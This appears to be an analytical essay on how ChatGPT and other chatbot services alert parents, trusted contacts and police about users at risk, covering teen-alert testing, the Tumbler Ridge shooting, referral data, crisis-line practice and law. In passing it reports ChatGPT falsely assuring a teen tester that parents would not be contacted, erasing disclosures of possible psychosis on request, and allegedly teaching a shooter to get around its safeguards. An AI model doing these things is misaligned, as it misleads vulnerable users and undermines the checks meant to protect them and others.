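| Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens (July–August) | One paid account, registered to a 13-year-old | 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 |
| After the launch (August–September) | A different paid account, registered to a 13-year-old | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 |
| New accounts | More than a dozen free accounts with no history | Conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour | 0 |

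The two larger tests produced four alerts from 1,440 prompts, three about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. In the first test, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other arrived three days after it. In the second, both alerts arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. Neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI did not send them again when testers kept raising the same subjects.

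Four in 1,440 does not measure the system's sensitivity. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts deserved a helpline or other resource, and many of those prompts concerned conditions, such as psychosis, that do not lead to parental alerts. A parent also would not want a separate message for every prompt about self-harm, and a single alert could be enough if it led to a good conversation at home.

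The new accounts provide a stronger test because every conversation on them contained explicit disclosures. Testers played four teenagers with detailed histories, including Amara, 14, who asked for help planning her death, and Elise, 16, who described hiding an eating disorder from her family. No alerts were sent. If there were 13 such accounts and all were ready to send alerts, a system that caught at least about a fifth of such conversations would very likely have sent one.

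In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI objects that much of the testing took place before the parent and teenage accounts had finished linking. A representative told Tech Times UK that the delay in linking comes from identity checks, and asked what would happen if the company linked a teenager to "a bad actor". OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in under an hour once accounts are linked.

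The Youth AI Safety Institute found in its records that some accounts had been linked for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI says it needs, and others for longer. Fowler, who works with the Institute, says the failures continued well beyond that window. But the Institute did not publish how many accounts were in each group. If only six had finished linking, the absence of alerts from them would be consistent with a system that catches nearly two-fifths of such conversations. That rate would still be poor for statements this explicit, but better than the headline result suggests.

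The Institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying history rather than on how serious any one conversation is. That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid, and had probably been linked for longer than the new accounts, which were free. One alert came on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account may have had only days of history. Testers could find out which difference matters by sending the same conversation from new and old accounts, free and paid, all linked a day earlier.

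### What ChatGPT told the teenagers

An alert matters less if the chatbot persuades a teenager to talk to someone. The Institute compared ChatGPT's replies before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, using 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource.

| ChatGPT's reply | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Recommended a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
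| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT pointed teenagers towards adults more often and towards hotlines less often. Nearly every reply to these prompts had contained a question before the launch, often a check on the teenager's safety, but only 13% did afterwards. OpenAI told Fried that in its own, larger data, hotline resources appeared more often for users under 18 over the same period. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teenage settings may not explain the differences.

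In one test, ChatGPT told someone posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although parental alerts were on. A reviewer, rather than ChatGPT, decides whether to send an alert, but a teenager is unlikely to make that distinction. Someone who confides because of such a promise has good reason to feel deceived if a parent then receives an email, and may not confide in a chatbot again.

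In another conversation, a tester described going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. A chatbot that deletes evidence of possible psychosis at the user's request will be less able to detect the symptoms if they return.

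### Parents' claims and teenagers' privacy

Parents have a strong claim to be told if their child may die, and they often don't already know. They can stay at home that night and take the child to a doctor, which neither OpenAI nor a 13-year-old can do. But many young people keep quiet because they fear adults will find out.

Teenagers have a stronger claim to privacy as they get older, but OpenAI's published rules for alerts are the same at 13 and at 17. At 18, the parental link ends and the alerts stop, leaving OpenAI with no one it may notify unless the young person sets up a trusted contact. A better design would make the change more gradual. A 16- or 17-year-old could help choose who receives the alert, and ChatGPT could invite them to name a trusted contact on their eighteenth birthday.

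Leaving messages out of the alert protects teenagers less than it seems to, because a frightened parent may demand the phone and read the conversations. A gay teenager who had told only ChatGPT about their sexuality could then lose control over who knows, even though OpenAI had disclosed nothing about it.

Some teenagers are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert. In the Institute's story, Amara's mother had died, her father was abusive, and she told ChatGPT that he would kill her if he found out. The Institute counted the lack of alerts on her accounts as a failure, but a reviewer who read that message might have had good reason not to contact her father. This doesn't explain why the other accounts produced no alerts, but it shows why a test should record whether the right person would have received the alert, as well as whether one arrived.

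OpenAI's identity checks can keep a stranger from posing as a parent, but they cannot detect an abusive parent. Amara could unlink her account from her father's, but he would then receive a notice. She also could not name an aunt as a trusted contact, because only adult users have that feature.

OpenAI could let teenagers register a second adult, such as a relative or school counsellor, and let reviewers alert that person instead when a conversation suggests that the parent is dangerous. Some teenagers would falsely accuse a parent to stop the parent from being alerted. But the second adult would still learn that the teenager was at risk, so a false accusation would usually do less harm than an alert to a violent parent.

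If a teenager registers as an adult, a parent cannot receive alerts from the account while OpenAI treats it as an adult's. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds while writing as young adolescents, and some stated that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that it looks for several signals before deciding, which can take up to two weeks, and adds some content protections in the meantime.

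### What other companies offer

By early 2026, other companies had announced mostly controls and activity reports, and few alerts about a user's mental state. They revise these features often, so some details may have changed.

Meta said in October 2025 that parents would be able to block teenagers' chats with its AI characters and see the topics their children discussed with its AI. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters. In February it announced that Instagram would tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searched for terms about suicide or self-harm, and said it was working on similar alerts for conversations with its AI. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some involving chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

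Google lets parents control a child's access to Gemini through Family Link, its parental control service, and notifies them when the child first uses the chatbot. This notice does not indicate that the child is in danger. In March 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, began sending parents weekly emails about how long a teenager spends on the service and which characters the teenager talks to most. In November 2025, it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats.

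Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm. When it finds them, the user sees a banner with links to helplines, but nobody else receives a message.

### Whether alerts reduce harm

No study seems to have shown that alerts from a chatbot company reduce suicide attempts, deaths or any other harm. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it has sent, how many were right or what the recipients did next. Stories of a parent arriving in time would be encouraging, but they could not show how often alerts made things worse or led other users to stop confiding in the chatbot.

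The closest comparison may be a programme in which suicidal teenagers chose adults to support them. King, Arango and colleagues (2019) followed 448 American adolescents who had been in psychiatric hospital. Half had taken part in the Youth-Nominated Support Team, in which the chosen adults received training and then weekly phone calls from staff for three months. After 11 to 14 years, two of the adolescents in the programme had died from any cause, compared with 13 of those who received only usual care.

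The result needs repeating because the numbers are small and the original trial found little benefit in the first year. It does suggest that a person chosen by a teenager can help. But those adults had training and regular advice, while a trusted contact gets one short message and a link to a help page.

OpenAI could test the feature by inviting a random half of its adult users to choose a contact, but detecting an effect on suicide attempts would take an enormous trial. If, for example, 0.6% of users attempt suicide each year, one in ten of those invited signs up, and alerts prevent a tenth of attempts among those who sign up, attempts in the invited group would fall by only 1%. The trial would then need about 26 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could learn something much sooner by asking users, a day after they received a warning, whether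 they had spoken to anyone and whether it had helped.

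## Referrals to police and emergency services

Rosa can choose Imran as her contact, but not the police officer who comes to her door. Officers can enter a home, seize guns and take someone to hospital for a psychiatric examination. They may therefore stop a killing that no relative could, but they may also injure or detain someone who was never dangerous. OpenAI tells the police about users who seem likely to hurt someone else, but mostly not about users who may hurt themselves. A shooting in Canada showed how important its threshold for telling the police is.

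### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company has since confirmed the ban and the discussion.

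At the time, OpenAI made referrals only when it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified planning that met this threshold.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

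The Canadian government summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. She also said that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria and would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort", according to The Logic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient" (both quoted by DW).

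Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general announced in July that the province was preparing its own case. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued in September. Their central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies this, saying that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part in the decision.

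### What OpenAI could have known in June

Judging the decision without hindsight means setting aside what happened in February and everything that came to light afterwards. A journalist published some of Van Rootselaar's conversations in September 2026, and they suggest that ChatGPT taught her how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, describes a November report of graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. Messages from after June may show that OpenAI should have found the second account sooner, but reviewers could not have read them when deciding what to do about the first account.

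The staff debate is better evidence because it took place before anyone was hurt. Some employees thought the messages were serious enough to call the police, so the warning was visible at the time. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often staff had such debates. If they debated 50 accounts that month and the other 49 users never hurt anyone, calling the police about all 50 would have been much harder to justify than this one case suggests.

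The threshold was also flawed because it required danger to be both credible and imminent. An attack eight months away is not imminent, however credible it is, so reviewers could have applied the rule correctly and still left a dangerous person unreported. Parents who found the same messages on a daughter's computer would tell someone without waiting for the danger to become imminent.

OpenAI was also missing most of the evidence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar had been hospitalised involuntarily, that police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and that they had once confiscated guns there and later returned them. According to The Decoder, she had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. If OpenAI had called in June, the police could have combined what they already knew with what OpenAI had read.

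It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already dealt with her more than once, and the guns she used were not the ones they had returned. But there were options between a police raid and silence. Threat assessment teams, which bring together mental health workers and police, can speak to a family or a school before deciding whether anyone needs to intervene. Banning the account did not involve such a team, and a Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

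O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is less informative than it seems, because the company already knew about the shooting by then. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with others flagged that month, remove the names and ask reviewers who had not seen any of them which they would refer. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message flagged in the past year for possible referral. That review could have provided the material for such a test.

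### How OpenAI now decides

In a post in April 2026, OpenAI described a process with four steps:

1. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and dismisses it, bans the user or passes it on.
3. Investigators examine the most serious cases in more depth and use structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
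4. If OpenAI concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

Reviewers no longer need to see a stated target, weapon and date. This change is sensible because someone planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot all three. But the danger must still be imminent, so a user who seems likely to act sometime in the next year may not meet the threshold.

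O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in the autumn of 2025, it could have applied them to the accounts it had banned that summer, and might have reported Van Rootselaar to the police before February.

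This process largely leaves out people who use ChatGPT through business plans. Mother Jones reports that there are more than nine million of them, and that the plans' terms mostly keep their conversations from OpenAI. The company reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but an industry source doubted that it would do so often. One threat assessment specialist had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, mostly about possible violence at work.

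### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI first published a figure for its referrals to law enforcement in *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, a post of 30 October 2026. It made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or about 15 a week. OpenAI has 900 million weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users over the quarter. The low number suggests that OpenAI refers only cases that look extreme, but readers cannot tell from it whether those were the right cases to refer.

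The post says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes both. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's government. The man was detained for 54 days and released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

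The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This objection is serious because the replies could show whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or being encouraged in a delusion. The dates put the start of his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

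If the man was planning a murder, the referral may have saved a child's life. But neither this case nor the one in Florida shows what happened after the other referrals. Outsiders can't judge those without several figures that OpenAI has not published.

| Missing figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Cases that reviewers examined but did not refer | How selective the referrals are |
| What the police found in each case, such as weapons, written plans or nothing | Roughly what share of referrals were right |
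| Later violence by users whom OpenAI had flagged or banned but not referred | How many dangerous people reviewers let go |
| Attacks by users whom the monitor never flagged | How many the monitor missed |
| Detentions, injuries and searches of people who turned out to be harmless | What the mistakes cost |
| Time between the first flag and the referral | Whether the police had a chance to act |

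Even with these figures, it would be hard to count how many attacks were prevented, because when officers visit someone and no attack follows, there may never have been going to be one. What officers find during the visit is better evidence than what happens afterwards, though a person can own a gun and write violent stories without planning to hurt anyone.

OpenAI has promised a report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Bot Mutiny notes that the October post also omits how many accounts the company banned or paused and how many chats ChatGPT ended. The yearly totals that Geist wants companies to publish would be an improvement, but they wouldn't show how many referrals prevented an attack and how many only frightened someone harmless, such as a novelist.

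### Danger to others and danger to oneself

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect people's privacy. Its April 2026 post keeps this policy. OpenAI notifies the police about risks to others, but it directs users at risk of self-harm to helplines and may alert a trusted contact or parent. Teenagers may be an exception, as *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* mentions that OpenAI might also notify law enforcement about a teenager at risk of self-harm. When the company launched parental controls in September 2025, it gave the example of a case where there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

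There are good reasons to treat threats to others differently from suicide risk. Consent matters less when someone else is in danger. The number of police visits could also be far higher for suicide risk. If OpenAI sent the police to just one in 1,000 of the roughly 1.35 million users who write about suicidal plans each week, they would make 1,350 visits a week, nearly 90 times its current rate of referrals.

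But the two dangers often occur in the same person. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts, and Mother Jones describes suicidality as a core factor in many mass shootings. The man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had written to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts and asked it what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. A reviewer who read the first of these messages and classified his account as a self-harm case might never have considered the others.

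Police can also ask OpenAI for a user's data. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI may release data without the usual legal process when it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). That person could be the user, for instance when a family reports a suicidal relative missing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments between January and June 2026. These are separate from the referrals OpenAI makes itself.

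### Crisis lines that send help without consent

Telephone crisis lines have had to decide for decades whether to send help without a caller's consent, and they disagree about it. Counsellors on 988, the American line, must first try to agree on a plan with the caller. If the caller is in immediate danger and will not accept any step towards safety, the counsellor can send emergency services without consent. The US government says that fewer than 2% of contacts lead to an emergency response, including responses that callers agree to.

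The share is much higher among callers in the greatest danger. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the line's predecessor in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about 25% of these calls, and worked with the caller on a way to stay safe in 76%.

Trans Lifeline, which is run by transgender people, does not call emergency services unless the caller agrees. It argues that police visits and forced hospital stays can traumatise callers and lead them to keep quiet next time. No trial has compared this policy with one that allows calls without consent, and one would be very difficult to run. People who fear the police may choose a line that promises not to call them, so the two groups of callers would differ from the start.

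A chatbot company is in a weaker position than either line. A counsellor who considers calling an ambulance is already talking to the person and can ask what would help, while OpenAI's reviewers only read the conversation. The reviewers also may not know where to send help, since O'Leary's letter promises local helplines "when a user's location is known".

### Facebook's referrals

Facebook is the nearest precedent for a technology company sending emergency services to its own users. In November 2017 it expanded its use of software that searched posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent. Trained staff reviewed what the software found and could contact local emergency services. The company left out the European Union, where data protection law is stricter. It reported more than 100 welfare checks in the first month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had helped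 first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year.

Singer (2018) described one such check in the New York Times. A woman in Ohio had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. Facebook called the police, and an officer found her. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but he told her she had to go to hospital, either voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there.

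The officer may well have been right, since a denial is weak evidence that someone is safe. But a count of people reached would include this woman whether she was hours from death or had exaggerated in a bad moment. Facebook did not publish how many of the 3,500 were in danger, how many were hospitalised against their will or how they were a year later. Barnett and Torous (2019) argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that such a programme resembled medical research and should meet similar standards of openness. Nearly nine years after Facebook's expansion, OpenAI also began its reporting with a count of this kind.

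### The case for sending someone

The strongest reason to send help is that a suicidal crisis often passes. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people whom others had physically stopped from attempting suicide in California. Decades later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. If most people who survive a crisis do not later die by suicide, it is very important to help someone through one, even if doing so makes them angry.

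Seiden had no comparison group of similar people whom nobody had stopped, so the study can't show how many lives the interventions saved. The people in it were also about to act in front of witnesses, which is far clearer evidence of danger than a message. Some chatbot users come close to this, such as an adult who writes that they have already begun an attempt. There is then no time to find their sister's number, and they may soon be unable to change their mind. For this case, OpenAI's April post describes nothing beyond telling the user to seek emergency help. Sending an ambulance would be justified even without the user's consent, if the company knew where to send it.

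Hospital admission can also help those in the most immediate danger. Ross, Bossarte and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors*, analysed the records of 196,610 American veterans who had sought care with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. They estimated that, overall, 11.9% of patients would attempt suicide within a year if admitted, compared with 12.0% if not. But for those who had made an attempt within the past day, admission lowered the risk by about seven to ten percentage points.

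The average effect of admission was near zero, but the researchers estimated that it reduced the risk for 28% of patients and increased it for 24%. They used statistical adjustment instead of random assignment, so they could not account for anything doctors knew about the sickest patients that was missing from the records. Most of the patients were middle-aged men, and the study did not separate forced admissions from voluntary ones.

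### When the police arrive

In many places, the people sent to help are armed police officers. In June 2020, police in Edmundston, New Brunswick, went to check on Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, because someone who knew her was worried about her safety. An officer shot and killed her. He said she had come towards him with a knife, and prosecutors brought no charges.

Ward, Cepeda and colleagues (2024) estimated in *National Burden of Injury and Deaths From Shootings by Police in the United States* that American police shot 1,769 people a year between 2015 and 2020, 55% of them fatally. Shootings connected with welfare checks or mental health needs were among the most likely to be fatal. The study cannot show how often welfare checks end in a shooting, because it covered only people whom police had shot and there is no national count of welfare checks. Most checks presumably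 end with a conversation.

The danger also depends on what the officers have been told. A referral that describes a user's violent messages may lead them to expect an attack, and they may then confront a frightened person with their guns drawn. Some places have mobile crisis teams made up of health workers, which are a better choice for a suicidal user who has threatened nobody. To use these teams, a company would need to know which places have them, and for OpenAI that means checking almost everywhere, because its users are so widely spread.

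### What forced hospital care does in uncertain cases

A police visit can lead to a forced stay in hospital. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied the effects of such stays in *A Danger to Self and Others*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, whichever doctor is available decides whether to hold a person who arrives for an emergency evaluation, and some doctors hold far more people than others. The study used this chance assignment to doctors because a direct comparison of people who were and were not hospitalised would be misleading, as the first group was more ill to begin with.

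For example, suppose two doctors each evaluate 1,000 similar people. The stricter doctor hospitalises 800, and 20 of the 1,000 later die by suicide or overdose. The more lenient doctor hospitalises 600, and 18 of the 1,000 die from the same causes. The groups differ only in that the stricter doctor hospitalised 200 more people, so, chance aside, the two extra deaths must come from those 200. Hospitalisation therefore raised their risk of death by 2 ÷ 200, or one percentage point.

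Using the real data, the researchers found that hospitalisation more than doubled the probability of dying by suicide or overdose in the three months after the evaluation. It also nearly doubled the probability of being charged with a violent crime. People who were hospitalised seem to have lost earnings and stable housing, which may explain part of the harm.

These results apply only to people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not. People so ill that every doctor would hospitalise them may benefit greatly. The method also assumes that strict and lenient doctors differ only in whom they hospitalise. If strict doctors also treated people worse in other ways, the estimated effect of hospitalisation would include the harm from that treatment. The county's hospitals and services may also be better or worse than those elsewhere.

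This group still matters to chatbot companies. Someone visibly in the middle of an attempt usually needs no careful judgement, but two doctors may well disagree about a person referred because of ambiguous messages. A company that refers more uncertain cases would send more people into the part of the system where this study found harm.

Forced care can also make people less open afterwards. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalised involuntarily. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had become unwilling to disclose suicidal feelings. The sample was small and not random.

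### The law in December 2026

American laws on companion chatbots mostly require companies to respond to the user, not to tell anyone else. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, possibly including general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Operators must publish a protocol online for responding to suicidal thoughts and refer users who express them to a crisis service. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

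From July 2027, operators must also give California's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual count of the crisis referrals they made. These referrals are messages to users, not calls to the police. A high count could mean that a chatbot recognises many people in danger or that it shows a helpline to everyone who mentions death, so the state will need other data to tell the difference.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 243 and the New York law do not require companies to look for mania or psychosis, so a company could comply with both laws and its chatbot could still help Rosa email her investors.

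US federal law allows providers of communication services to disclose messages to the police in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but does not require them to. It is unclear whether the duty that *Tarasoff* placed on therapists extends to chatbot companies. Federal law does require online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Those reports go to a national clearing house and often concern images that software can match against known ones, whereas someone has to interpret a threat.

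The European Union already imposes a broader duty. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly inform the authorities. It is unsettled whether a company that stores private chatbot conversations counts as a hosting service. The duty covers only suspected crimes, so it would not normally apply to a user who threatens only their own life.

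Canadian privacy law already allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. After Tumbler Ridge, Eby asked the federal government for rules on when AI companies must contact the police. According to The Logic, federal ministers said they would use two planned bills, on privacy and online harms, to impose changes on OpenAI if it did not change its practices itself. Canada does not yet seem to require companies to report chatbot users who threaten violence.

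Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR in September 2026 that governments had not created any meaningful independent authority over these companies. He favours requiring them to report violent threats. A judge may rule on whether they must do so before a legislature does, because the Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of failing to notify the police. If the families win, other companies will have a strong reason to report more users, even if no statute requires it.
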